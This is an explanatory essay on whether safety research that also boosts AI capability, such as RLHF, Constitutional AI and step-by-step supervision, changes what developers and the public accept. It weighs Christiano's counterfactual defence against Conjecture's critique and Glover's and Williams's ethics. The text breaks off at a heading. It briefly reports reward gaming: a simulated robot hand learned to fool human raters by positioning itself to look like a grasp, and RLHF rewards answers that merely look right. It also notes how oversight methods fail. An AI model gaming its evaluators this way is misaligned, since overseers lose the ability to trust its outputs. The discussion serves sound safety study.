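# Do safety researchers who produce capability-relevant methods change what others accept in AI development?

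## What are capability-relevant safety methods, and how could they affect what others accept?

A capability-relevant safety method is a technique developed for safety that also makes AI systems more capable, more useful or easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs people tend to prefer. Researchers worried about the long-run dangers of AI did much of the early work on RLHF. Companies now use it to turn raw language models, which only continue a piece of text, into assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks.

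Well-known safety researchers influence what their colleagues treat as normal, and what customers, company boards and governments treat as safe enough. People who defend capability-relevant safety work usually leave this influence out and consider only how AI development would differ if these particular researchers hadn't done the work. They may leave it out because it is much harder to measure than a test score.

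### Why overseeing capable AI is hard

Developers steer AI systems largely by having people judge their outputs, then training the systems to produce more outputs like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes cases where the judging went wrong. In one, people watched a two-dimensional rendering of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. In another, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

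A second camera angle would probably solve the problem with the robot hand, but the summaries are more worrying. Casper and colleagues class people's poor judgement of hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF, which better practice can reduce but not remove. They add that training on human approval rewards a model for answers that merely look right. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out a further problem, which is that an AI agent can act faster than a person can review its work.

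Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Many proposals break a hard judgement into pieces that a person can check, then combine the results. Others give part of the judging to another AI system. In debate, for instance, two systems argue opposite sides and a human judges the arguments instead of the underlying task.

The evidence that these methods work is mixed. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and their own unaided performance. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) modelled a weaker system overseeing a stronger one in four games. When the gap between the two systems was 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players,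 oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games.

Sources even disagree about whether anyone uses scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company running such protocols in production. Yet Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about scalable oversight, described an automated reviewer that checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. The two sources probably define the term differently. *Comprehension Audits* uses it for formal protocols, whereas Trębacz means anything that keeps human checking in step with AI output. Under the looser definition, oversight tools are harder to distinguish from products. The reviewer and the system that writes the code are the same model, Codex, which OpenAI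 sells to programmers.

### How RLHF works

RLHF has three steps, which developers repeat as the model changes.

1. Collect comparisons. The developer samples two or more answers to the same prompt, and paid labellers mark which they prefer.
2. Fit a reward model. A second model learns to predict the labellers' choices by giving each answer $x$ a score $\hat r(x)$. Training usually minimises $-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_{\text{preferred}}) - \hat r(x_{\text{rejected}})\big)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the other's.
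3. Train against the reward model. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward, adjusts the original model to maximise $\mathbb{E}[\hat r(x)] - \beta D(\pi, \pi_0)$. The first term is the average score of its answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its size.

In the third step, the reward model replaces the human labellers, so any mistake they made consistently becomes part of the training target.

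Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the procedure to OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI's alignment team, which was responsible for making models do what people intend, ran the project and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the tuned models' answers contained invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, the tuned models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but they did no better on two tests of social bias. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's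 original training.

So one cheap procedure made the models more truthful, somewhat more civil and far more useful, partly because a labeller gives one verdict on a whole answer. The labeller may prefer an answer because it is true, because it is polite, or because the arithmetic is right, and the reward model combines all of that into a single score. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences for everyday tasks can amount to making models more intelligent. A raw language model also has a good deal of ability that it does not use, because it is trained to predict likely text rather than to help the reader. Teaching it to follow instructions brings that ability out.

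The procedure does not inherently favour safety. Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned models, when instructed to be as biased as possible, produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained to be both helpful and harmless. The paper also describes an accident in which researchers tuning an earlier model got a sign wrong in the code, which trained the model to write natural prose with negative sentiment.

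### AI feedback and step-by-step supervision

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so an obvious alternative is to have a model make them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*, using a short list of written principles. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to elicit harm, criticises its answer using one principle, rewrites it, and repeats the process with other principles. The researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace the human labels for harmlessness, but the human labels for helpfulness remain, and the rest of the training proceeds as in RLHF.

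About ten principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels, and the resulting models were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Earlier models had often dodged awkward questions, while the new ones explained why they were refusing. The researchers' motives included safety and saving time, since a developer can change a model's behaviour by editing the principles instead of collecting new labels. They also warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions get made.

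Step-by-step supervision grades the steps of a solution, whereas ordinary outcome supervision grades only the final answer and can give full marks to a solution that is right by luck. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of mathematical solutions up to the first mistake, collecting about 800,000 labels. Their reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. They generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, which solved 78.2% of a sample of problems from a hard mathematics benchmark. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step-based reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for one trained on outcomes.

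Those figures measure how well the grader picks among answers. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the answering model against it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) later proved that, under standard assumptions, learning from outcomes is not inherently much harder than learning from feedback on each step, so any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Still, a grader that finds the faulty line in a proof lets people see where the reasoning failed and also gets more right answers out of the same model, and it would be hard to publish one benefit without the other.

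### Alignment tax and capability externality

Alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) puts the performance part as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is a score on general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. The tax is negative if the model scores higher after safety training. Safety researchers have a good reason to want a negative tax. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax.

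Whether RLHF carries an alignment tax, meaning a loss of capability, depends on the model and the test. Bai and Jones's group at Anthropic found that small models got worse across a wide range of evaluations, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters held steady or improved. Ouyang and colleagues saw losses on several public benchmarks, including French-to-English translation, and recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports a tax that grew as the reward rose. Lightman and colleagues claimed a negative tax for step-by-step supervision, but they compared it with outcome supervision, not with an untreated model. A company selling an assistant will mostly care whether users like it better, and RLHF improved models on that measure from the start.

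A capability externality is the speed-up in AI capabilities that safety work causes as a by-product. Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced the idea and gave RLHF-style preference learning as one example. It overlaps with a negative alignment tax, but the tax compares two versions of one system, while the externality concerns the progress of the field. A method could improve every model it is applied to and still have almost no externality if rivals already had something as good. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider such externalities bad in themselves, but they ask researchers to measure safety and general capability side by side and to claim a safety gain only where the balance between the two has improved.

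### Technical content, example and credibility

The direct effect of a piece of work is the difference its technical content makes, after allowing for others who would have done the same work. It includes the safety gain and the capability externality. A norm effect is a change in the behavior of other researchers or developers caused by seeing what safety researchers do or approve. Legitimation is the increased acceptance that a product, company or line of research gains from its association with safety.

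An invented case helps distinguish these. Suppose a respected safety team at an AI company builds a grader that reads long technical answers from AI systems and marks the passages most likely to be wrong. Reviewers who use it catch 80 of every 100 errors, up from 50. The team publishes the design and the training data.

Other developers copy the grader and catch more errors. They also use its scores as a reward in training, so their next models write better technical answers and win more customers. Suppose further that a university group would have published much the same thing eight months later. The direct effect is then whatever those eight months were worth, good and bad together. (How often someone else really would have done the work is a dispute of its own.)

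Meanwhile, a doctoral student who had avoided projects that raise model performance reads the paper, recognises the names on it and decides that such projects are fine. A team at a rival company starts publishing similar results that it had kept to itself. This is the norm effect, and it can happen even if neither the student nor the team uses the grader. If the paper had instead left out the recipe for using the grader as a reward, and explained why, some readers might have held back too.

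Then a start-up launches an AI adviser for hospitals and announces that every answer passes the safety team's grader. One hospital's purchasing committee can't test this, but it knows the team's reputation, so it signs. The grader may never have been tried on medical text. Calling this legitimation is not an accusation, since the grader might work well on medicine and deserve some of the committee's trust. The problem is that the committee would have signed even if the grader worked badly.

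Safety researchers have noticed some of these effects in their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that good research sets precedents for a field, and they consider such indirect effects integral to reducing risk. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a habit of calling research safety-relevant because a safety team or famous safety researcher produced it. Bai and Jones's group hoped their RLHF results would give readers compelling evidence that AI can become safer and more useful at once.

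In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that if they and others kept failing to align language models, the failure would be a persuasive argument for more cautious norms about scaling up and deploying them. They did not state the converse, but it follows fairly naturally that visible success removes this argument, whether or not the method will work on much stronger systems.

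There are also warnings about misplaced trust. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes an oversight method and warns in its ethics statement that such techniques could produce a false sense of safety. Trębacz named over-reliance by programmers as a new risk of OpenAI's code reviewer. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika responded to the objection that safety work leads companies to deploy models earlier. They argued that many companies had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, but also told the field to stay on guard. That answer is less convincing now that the large developers have safety teams and publish their work.

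These examples don't show that norm effects and legitimation are large. The student might have changed course anyway, and the hospital might have bought the product because of its price. The dispute over whether RLHF research hastened ChatGPT and the race that followed has been hard to settle partly because it involves all these effects. The question is whether norm effects and legitimation can outweigh the direct effect. If they can, a method whose technical content does good on balance could still leave the world less safe, and one whose technical content does some harm could be worth publishing for the example it sets.

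## How does the direct counterfactual argument justify this work?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and for part of that time led the team that applied it to language models. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, he published a defence of the research, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He claims that the research brought forward work on harder safety problems and sped up AI in general by very little. His counterfactual argument compares what happened with what would have happened if he and his colleagues had done something else, so it depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work.

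### What early RLHF research was for

Christiano had thought since 2015 that training on human evaluations, perhaps made with help from other AI systems, was the simplest plausible way to align AI. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, partly because people judge hard tasks badly and partly because a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to objected that human judgements cost too much to train on. They saw no reason to think about the deeper difficulties of a method they didn't expect anyone to use, and Christiano worked on RLHF partly to change that.

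Most of the benefits he claims follow from this. It is hard to study how RLHF fails without having RLHF. It is also hard to interest people in speculative problems that RLHF wouldn't fix while models still have many ordinary problems that it would. Much of the older alignment theory mattered only if learning from human feedback took impractically many examples, so finding out whether it did helped researchers choose what to work on. People who have made one awkward scheme work can also better judge whether a more complicated one is feasible.

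Two later proposals, debate and recursive reward modelling (in which AI assistants trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next system), also need a reward model like the one in RLHF. The team's history fits this account. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 intending to start with RLHF and then work on debate. The team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and later began work on tasks where the human judges needed AI help with parts of the problem.

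It is less clear how much of this benefit arrived early enough to matter. In the discussion under his post, Christiano said the argument he found most compelling against the work's impact was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that work at small scale. This makes the benefit smaller, regardless of how much harm the work did.

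### Why the speed-up should be small

Christiano generally expects capability progress from safety research to be a small part of the total, because safety researchers are a small part of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, when another 500 people did non-technical safety work. Six hundred people would be 1% of a field of 60,000 or 10% of a field of 6,000, so the share depends heavily on who counts as an AI researcher. The share is also a poor guide to any one person's effect. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in those years.

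Safety researchers also don't choose their projects to speed up AI development, so they should find capability gains less often than people who are looking for them. And when many people are already working on a problem, a few more add less than their proportional share.

The argument also depends on how replaceable the work was. Christiano thought in January 2023 that imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. As AI products became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would develop RLHF. He believed the field would get it eventually, so his claim is about how much later it would have come.

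The next month, the AI safety company Conjecture replied with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which objects that research is not an efficient market. Few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so a method that looks obvious to one researcher could go unused for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, where the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known. Christiano replied under the post that laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and that it caught on about when models became good enough to benefit. If that is right, the delay made almost no difference. The example therefore can't settle much without some evidence of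 what earlier models would have gained.

Conjecture also argued that small early gains compound into large ones. This is true of the level of capability but not, under simple exponential growth, of the date at which AI becomes dangerous, as a commenter pointed out. Suppose capability $K$ grows at a constant rate $k$, so that $K(t) = K_0 e^{kt}$. A discovery that raises capability by a fraction $\varepsilon$ brings every later milestone forward by

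$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{k}$$

and this amount stays the same however far away the milestone is. If capability doubles every year, a 1% gain today brings each later milestone forward by about five days. Conjecture's graph gave a more alarming impression because the "small" gain drawn on it was equal to a third or more of the time remaining. Other growth models, such as one in which the growth rate itself rises with capability, could behave differently. So could a discovery that attracts a lot of new investment.

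### Would holding back only store up a jump?

An overhang is a gap between what AI systems could already do and what people have got out of them or noticed. Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would have created one. People would have underestimated language models for longer, which would have slowed progress until they discovered their mistake. Progress would then have been faster and more abrupt. He argues that spending works similarly, because if the field spends less now, it can scale up faster later from a lower starting point. He would much rather the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

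The timing matters because he expects most of the useful safety work to happen late, when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous and that actually show the worrying behaviour. Christiano's comments on Conjecture's post put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose making AI look better a year sooner brings dangerous AI forward by only half a year, since computing power, investment and training people all take time of their own. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the loss is

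$$1 \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 0$$

and the speed-up costs nothing on balance. Both inputs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If later years are worth only 1.2 times as much, the world recovers 60% of what it lost.

Christiano thought faster progress had probably switched from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and he did not use the overhang argument to claim that it is good. Conjecture put the switch at about GPT-2. The argument therefore only lowers the estimate of harm, by an amount that depends on when the work happens.

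Conjecture's main objection was that nobody can cleanly separate closing an overhang from discovering a new capability. Getting more out of an existing model also teaches developers how to build the next one. A commenter on the post said that closing an overhang would be clearly good only if it were almost certain to close anyway and closing it early had no effect on what came after. The second condition is hard to meet because an impressive demonstration can attract money and people that stay. A reader commenting on Christiano's post asked why people couldn't decide together not to rush once they discovered the gap. The overhang argument assumes that they won't. That was a fair assumption about a competitive industry in 2023, but it is a prediction about what developers will accept, and safety researchers may have some influence over what they accept.

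### The A × B × C estimate

Christiano complained that critics rarely put numbers on any of this. In a February 2023 comment on Conjecture's post, he offered a simple model with three quantities.

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity, as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
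- B is how much those researchers speed up capabilities by accident, if they ignore the issue when choosing projects, relative to how much they would speed them up by trying. He guessed 10%.
- C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, relative to the good of bringing safety research forward by a month. He guessed 10, and called this conservative.

To see why the three multiply, let all the safety researchers work for one month. Safety research advances by a month, and we can call the value of that $g$. If the same people had worked on capabilities, they would have supplied a share $A$ of that month's progress. By accident they supply only a fraction $B$ of this, so capabilities arrive $A \times B$ months sooner. Each of those months does harm worth $C \times g$. Hence

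$$\frac{\text{harm}}{\text{benefit}} = \frac{(A \times B) \times (C \times g)}{g} = A \times B \times C$$

With Christiano's values this comes to between 1% and 10%.

For example, in a field of 20,000 AI researchers, 1,000 of whom work on safety, A is 5%. Over a year, the safety researchers advance safety research by twelve months. If they had all worked on capabilities instead, they would have contributed 5% of twelve months, or 0.6 months. Their accidental contribution is a tenth of that, 0.06 months, or a little under two days. Multiplying by 10 gives a harm equivalent to losing 0.6 months of safety research, which is 5% of the twelve months gained.

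C is the least intuitive of the three. If dangerous AI arrives a month sooner, there is a month less for everything that might help, including regulation, public debate, security and safety research. If safety research is about a tenth of all that useful activity, the lost month would have been worth about ten times as much as a month of safety research alone. On this reading, C doesn't depend on how terrible a catastrophe would be, because that affects the value of safety research too and cancels out.

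Christiano thought the harm was smaller still. In the model, safety research is only a tenth of what makes AI safer, but capability research is all of what brings dangerous AI closer. Computing power, experience with products and the training of new staff also bring it closer, and he put capability research at less than 30% of the total. That would reduce the harm in the example from 5% to at most 1.5%, and his own estimate was about 1%.

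He also thought avoidance would do safety research a lot of harm. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the rest and get in each other's way. He guessed that this would be at least two to four times worse than cutting all safety work by 30%. That would be too much to give up to avoid a loss of a few per cent.

The conclusion depends most on B. Christiano reported that many people in the safety community seemed to put it near 1, and near 10 for the alignment work they considered good. A value above 1 sounds odd, since it means that safety researchers speed up capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose. It could happen if they tend to find useful ideas that the rest of the field isn't looking for. With C fixed at 10, the cost as a share of the benefit is:

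| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano accepted that the issue would be worth thinking about if B were 1 and a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 10.

B is also an average over all safety work. It could be 10% even if nine projects in ten had no effect on capabilities and the tenth had as much as deliberate capability research. The estimate is therefore a decent argument against telling every safety researcher to worry about capabilities, but it is weak evidence that a particular method is acceptable. Christiano himself said that a more sophisticated version would focus on narrower types of work. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023) tries to adapt the model to single publications, replacing A with the ratio of people who would use a result for safety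 to people who would use it for capabilities. Its author admits that hard numbers are essentially impossible to get, and later endorsed the post less strongly after deciding that newcomers like themselves couldn't judge such risks well.

The value of C has probably changed too. Christiano thought it had been much lower than 10 in the past, when people were doing little useful preparation, and expected it to rise as the wider world responded to AI. That helps his defence of work done between 2017 and 2020 but weakens it for similar work now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI in 2017 and is now Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower capability progress so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that even an extra year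 or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

That statement alone doesn't raise C, because time used only for alignment research is worth exactly as much as the research. But Amodei also wants the time for outside evaluators, common standards and agreements between governments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal. If so much depends on things other than safety research, C could be well above 10. With A and B both at 10%, C would have to reach 100 before the harm equalled the benefit.

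Another objection is that alignment research has to proceed in sequence, while capability work can be divided among many people. If so, extra staff could not fully make up for the time safety research loses. Christiano disagreed and said he had seen no real evidence for the claim.

### If others would have done it, what was gained?

A reader of Christiano's post replied that the safety researchers who developed RLHF either achieved nothing, because other people would have developed it anyway, or are responsible for the harm it did by advancing capabilities, because nobody else would have developed it.

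Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. He thought most achievements in science and engineering consist of making something happen earlier. By the reader's logic, scaling up language models would also have no effect on AI progress, since someone would have done it eventually. As for the other half of the dilemma, even if the harm is real, it still has to be weighed against the benefits.

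This is correct, but it limits what replaceability can do for the defence. Say that the researchers brought RLHF forward by $T$ months, that each month of having it early is worth $s$ to safety, and that each month does harm $h$ through faster capabilities. The net effect is

$$T \times (s - h)$$

If someone else was close behind, $T$ is small and the net effect is small too, but its sign doesn't change. Work that does more harm than good over five years also does so over five weeks. The argument that someone else would have done the work can therefore show that it mattered little, but not that it was worth doing.

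Replaceability favours this work only if the benefit and the harm fall at different times. Christiano suggests that they did, saying that his team did RLHF before it was a big deal commercially and that others would have done it later, when it mattered to them. In those early years $h$ would have been close to zero, because there was hardly any product to improve, while safety researchers could already build on the method. By the time companies had a strong reason to want RLHF, it would have been available to them even without his team.

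The argument requires that safety researchers made good use of the early years and that their head start ran out before the commercial value arrived. Christiano's admission about debate and GPT-3 suggests that they got less from those years than he had hoped. Oliver Habryka, who argued with Christiano under the post, disputed that the head start had run out by then. He noted that when ChatGPT came out, no capability-focused laboratory had its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought that the team behind ChatGPT would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway.

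Doing the work differently has a separate benefit, which doesn't depend on $T$ in the same way. Christiano wanted developers to adopt a clean method with a reward they could adjust, instead of a collection of hacks without that control. If the field would otherwise have settled on the hacks, the improvement could last long after others caught up. But he also said that the most likely world without RLHF was one where the hacks worked just as well, which would make this benefit smaller.

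So the dilemma fails logically, but Christiano's reply leaves the historical question open. His case for RLHF rests much more on what safety researchers could do with a few extra years of it than on the claim that someone else would have developed it.

### Where influence enters the argument

Nearly all the premises that keep the harm small concern technical content, and they would not change if every safety researcher published anonymously. A counts researchers, so a famous researcher counts the same as an unknown one. B measures the capability progress their work produces. Diminishing returns concern the supply of effort, and replaceability depends on whether someone else would have found the same method.

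C and the overhang argument differ because they depend on how investors, governments and the public respond to AI. But Christiano treats those responses as reactions to what AI can do, not to who built it or who seemed to approve.

He does count influence as a benefit. He had considered running the 2017 project with feedback generated by an algorithm, which would have been enough to show that a model could learn from a practical amount of it. Amodei persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. The project was partly meant to convince other researchers that the approach was practical and that its remaining problems deserved attention. If the demonstration could do that, it could also convince people who only wanted better products, and the three-factor estimate counts them only through whatever they contribute to B.

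Christiano considered two objections of this kind. The first is that RLHF gives developers a false sense of security by covering up problems that they would otherwise fix more deeply. He replied that they would use RLHF or some cruder patch anyway, and that it is too optimistic to expect superficial faults to force a deep fix. The second is that the whole approach can't work, and that research on it dilutes what should be a firm consensus against it. He agreed that this would be a powerful argument if the approach couldn't work, largely because most of the benefits would then be unreal, but he didn't accept that premise. His replies concern what developers would do without RLHF and whether the method can work. He didn't address how much weight other people give to the fact that safety researchers chose RLHF.

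In the same discussion, he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact came from safety-motivated people being involved in training language models at all, not from RLHF.

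## What does "someone else would do it anyway" leave out?

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) considers the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. In one example, a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he doesn't. Glover, a philosopher, thought anyone who judges actions by their consequences would find this argument very hard to answer. He also saw that it would excuse a great deal, including working as a hired killer, since somebody else can always be found to do it.

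Christiano's defence of RLHF is milder because he thought the research did good, but both arguments largely leave out who is seen doing the work.

### The weapons scientist's side effects

Glover's main reply is that even if the laboratory would make the same weapons without this scientist, the total consequences of his decision may differ, partly because he could have done something else. The other applicants probably don't choose jobs by their usefulness to society, so he is more likely than they are to do something useful instead.

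The scientist also influences other people. Colleagues who know him and respect his views may think better of weapons research once he takes it up. Glover argues that refusing on principle has value, which people overlook when they object that whoever took the job would have the same effect. A scientist who refuses on moral grounds may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he is free to campaign against the research. He could campaign against it while doing it, but most people would think him a hypocrite. If he takes the job, the disappointed candidates will grumble about the shortage of posts and do nothing to discredit the research.

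A little algebra separates the two parts of this answer. Let $E_{\text{self}}$ be the acceptance that the research gains when this scientist does it, $E_{\text{other}}$ the acceptance it gains when his replacement does it, and $R$ the acceptance it loses because he refused. By taking the job instead of refusing it, he raises its acceptance by

$$E_{\text{self}} - (E_{\text{other}} - R) = (E_{\text{self}} - E_{\text{other}}) + R$$

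The objection assumes that $E_{\text{self}}$ and $E_{\text{other}}$ are equal. Even if they are, $R$ remains if people notice the refusal and know the reason for it. $R is zero for a scientist who turns the job down quietly or says that the pay was too low. And if his colleagues respect him more than they respect his replacement, $E_{\text{self}}$ is greater than $E_{\text{other}}$.

Glover did not think side effects always settle the matter. He wrote that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell might have mattered enormously, but most people attract much less attention. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do no harm on balance by taking the job. Glover thought a consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their consequences, should accept the argument in such a case.

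### Spirals, small shares and fairness

Glover calls self-reinforcing side effects spirals. When people see others abandoning a currency, for example, they lose confidence and abandon it too, which reduces confidence further. A spiral can also help a small political party, because each rise in its vote makes it look more worth voting for. Nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, but Glover thought that a rational consequentialist must still allow for spirals whenever they are possible.

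One person's contribution to a spiral may be too small to notice. Glover imagines a village where a hundred people are eating lunch when a hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds a hundred beans and nobody would miss one, so every bandit decides that he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

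The principle matters for norm effects because one safety team's paper will rarely change what the field accepts by a detectable amount. If a hundred such papers together make a visible difference, each still contributes a share of it. But Glover treats elections differently, since an extra vote has no effect on who wins unless it makes or breaks a tie. When there is a sharp threshold like this, the chance of being the one who crosses it is what counts. A team that thinks its paper has a 5% chance of persuading nine other teams to publish similar work should count an expected effect of 0.45 teams, even though the most likely effect is none.

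Fairness is harder to fit into the calculation. The philosopher David Lyons argued that people who benefit from a shared practice have some duty to do their part, even when enough others are already doing theirs. He compared this to pushing a car uphill when eight people have offered to help and six would be enough. Glover replied that anyone who stops pushing makes the car heavier for the others, whereas nobody finds it harder to vote because someone else stayed at home. A consequentialist can therefore object on these grounds to someone who stops pushing, but not to someone who doesn't vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover, points out that people who care about fairness would say that shirking is wrong whether or not it burdens anyone. That may be right, but a strict consequentialist can't object to shirking for that reason.

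If several teams hold back a capability-relevant method and one publishes it, the others lose citations, recruits or customers to that team, so they give up more by holding back than they did before. "Someone else would do it anyway" leaves out this effect, which should count when a team decides whether to publish.

Glover rejected the question "what if everyone did that?" Following Lyons, he argued that a fair version of the question must describe the whole situation, including that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. The fair version usually gives the same answer as asking about one scientist, unless many similar researchers are in effect making a single decision. So a consequentialist can count all of Glover's side effects and spirals, but only the part of fairness that concerns burdens on others.

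### George the chemist

Bernard Williams described a similar scientist in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J.J.C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the post will go to a man with no such scruples who would push the research along faster. The older chemist wants George partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

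Utilitarians, who want to bring about as much happiness as possible, should apparently tell George to accept, because there would be slightly less weapons research and his family would be better off. Williams disagreed. He thought each person has a special responsibility for their own actions, beyond their responsibility for what others do. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. Williams thought that asking him to drop that because another man's plans change which choice produces the most happiness cuts him off from his own convictions, and he called this an attack on George's integrity.

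Glover disagreed, arguing that keeping one's hands clean can leave other people to suffer the harm. He also objected that the view relies on a doubtful moral difference between acting and failing to act, although Williams had said he relied mainly on the difference between one's own projects and someone else's.

Williams's objection doesn't depend on anyone hearing about George's decision, so it isn't about how his choice affects what others accept. The objection fits a safety researcher who thinks a project is harmful and joins only because somebody worse would otherwise take the job. It is much weaker against Christiano, because his work on RLHF came from his own convictions, whatever its effects.

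Williams considered whether George's example might influence others, which he called the precedent effect. He agreed with Edmund Burke that people tend to feel they may do what someone else has done. But the effect depends on how public the act is and on the person's standing. George is too obscure to set a precedent, and other chemists have probably made up their minds about such weapons already.

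Williams added that a harmful precedent must rest on a confusion. If George does the best thing available to him and others copy him with bad results, they must have misread his example. Their situation must differ from his in some way that matters, since otherwise they would be doing the best thing too. Williams said such confusions are common, so a precedent can still do harm. In AI, a team might publish a capability-relevant method because it has a specific safety use in mind, and a company with no such use might take the paper as a sign that the work is acceptable.

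The argument assumes that people who copy the work are trying to do what is best. A company that only wants a better product could copy it without being confused. It may have noticed that the work attracts less criticism than it used to.

Arguing that someone else would do the work anyway can itself set a bad precedent. Glover suggested that people should sometimes keep quiet about this argument even when it is sound, because others will use it badly. A careful public defence of one project gives readers an excuse for worse ones. But if researchers keep their reasoning secret, nobody can check their estimate of how likely others were to do the work.

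Williams also warned that claims about remote effects are usually very uncertain, and that some would seem absurd if they didn't happen to support the respectable conclusion. That is a fair worry about norm effects in AI, because people can easily assume that a famous researcher's choice changes everyone else's. It helps to explain how this would happen.

### How an example changes behaviour

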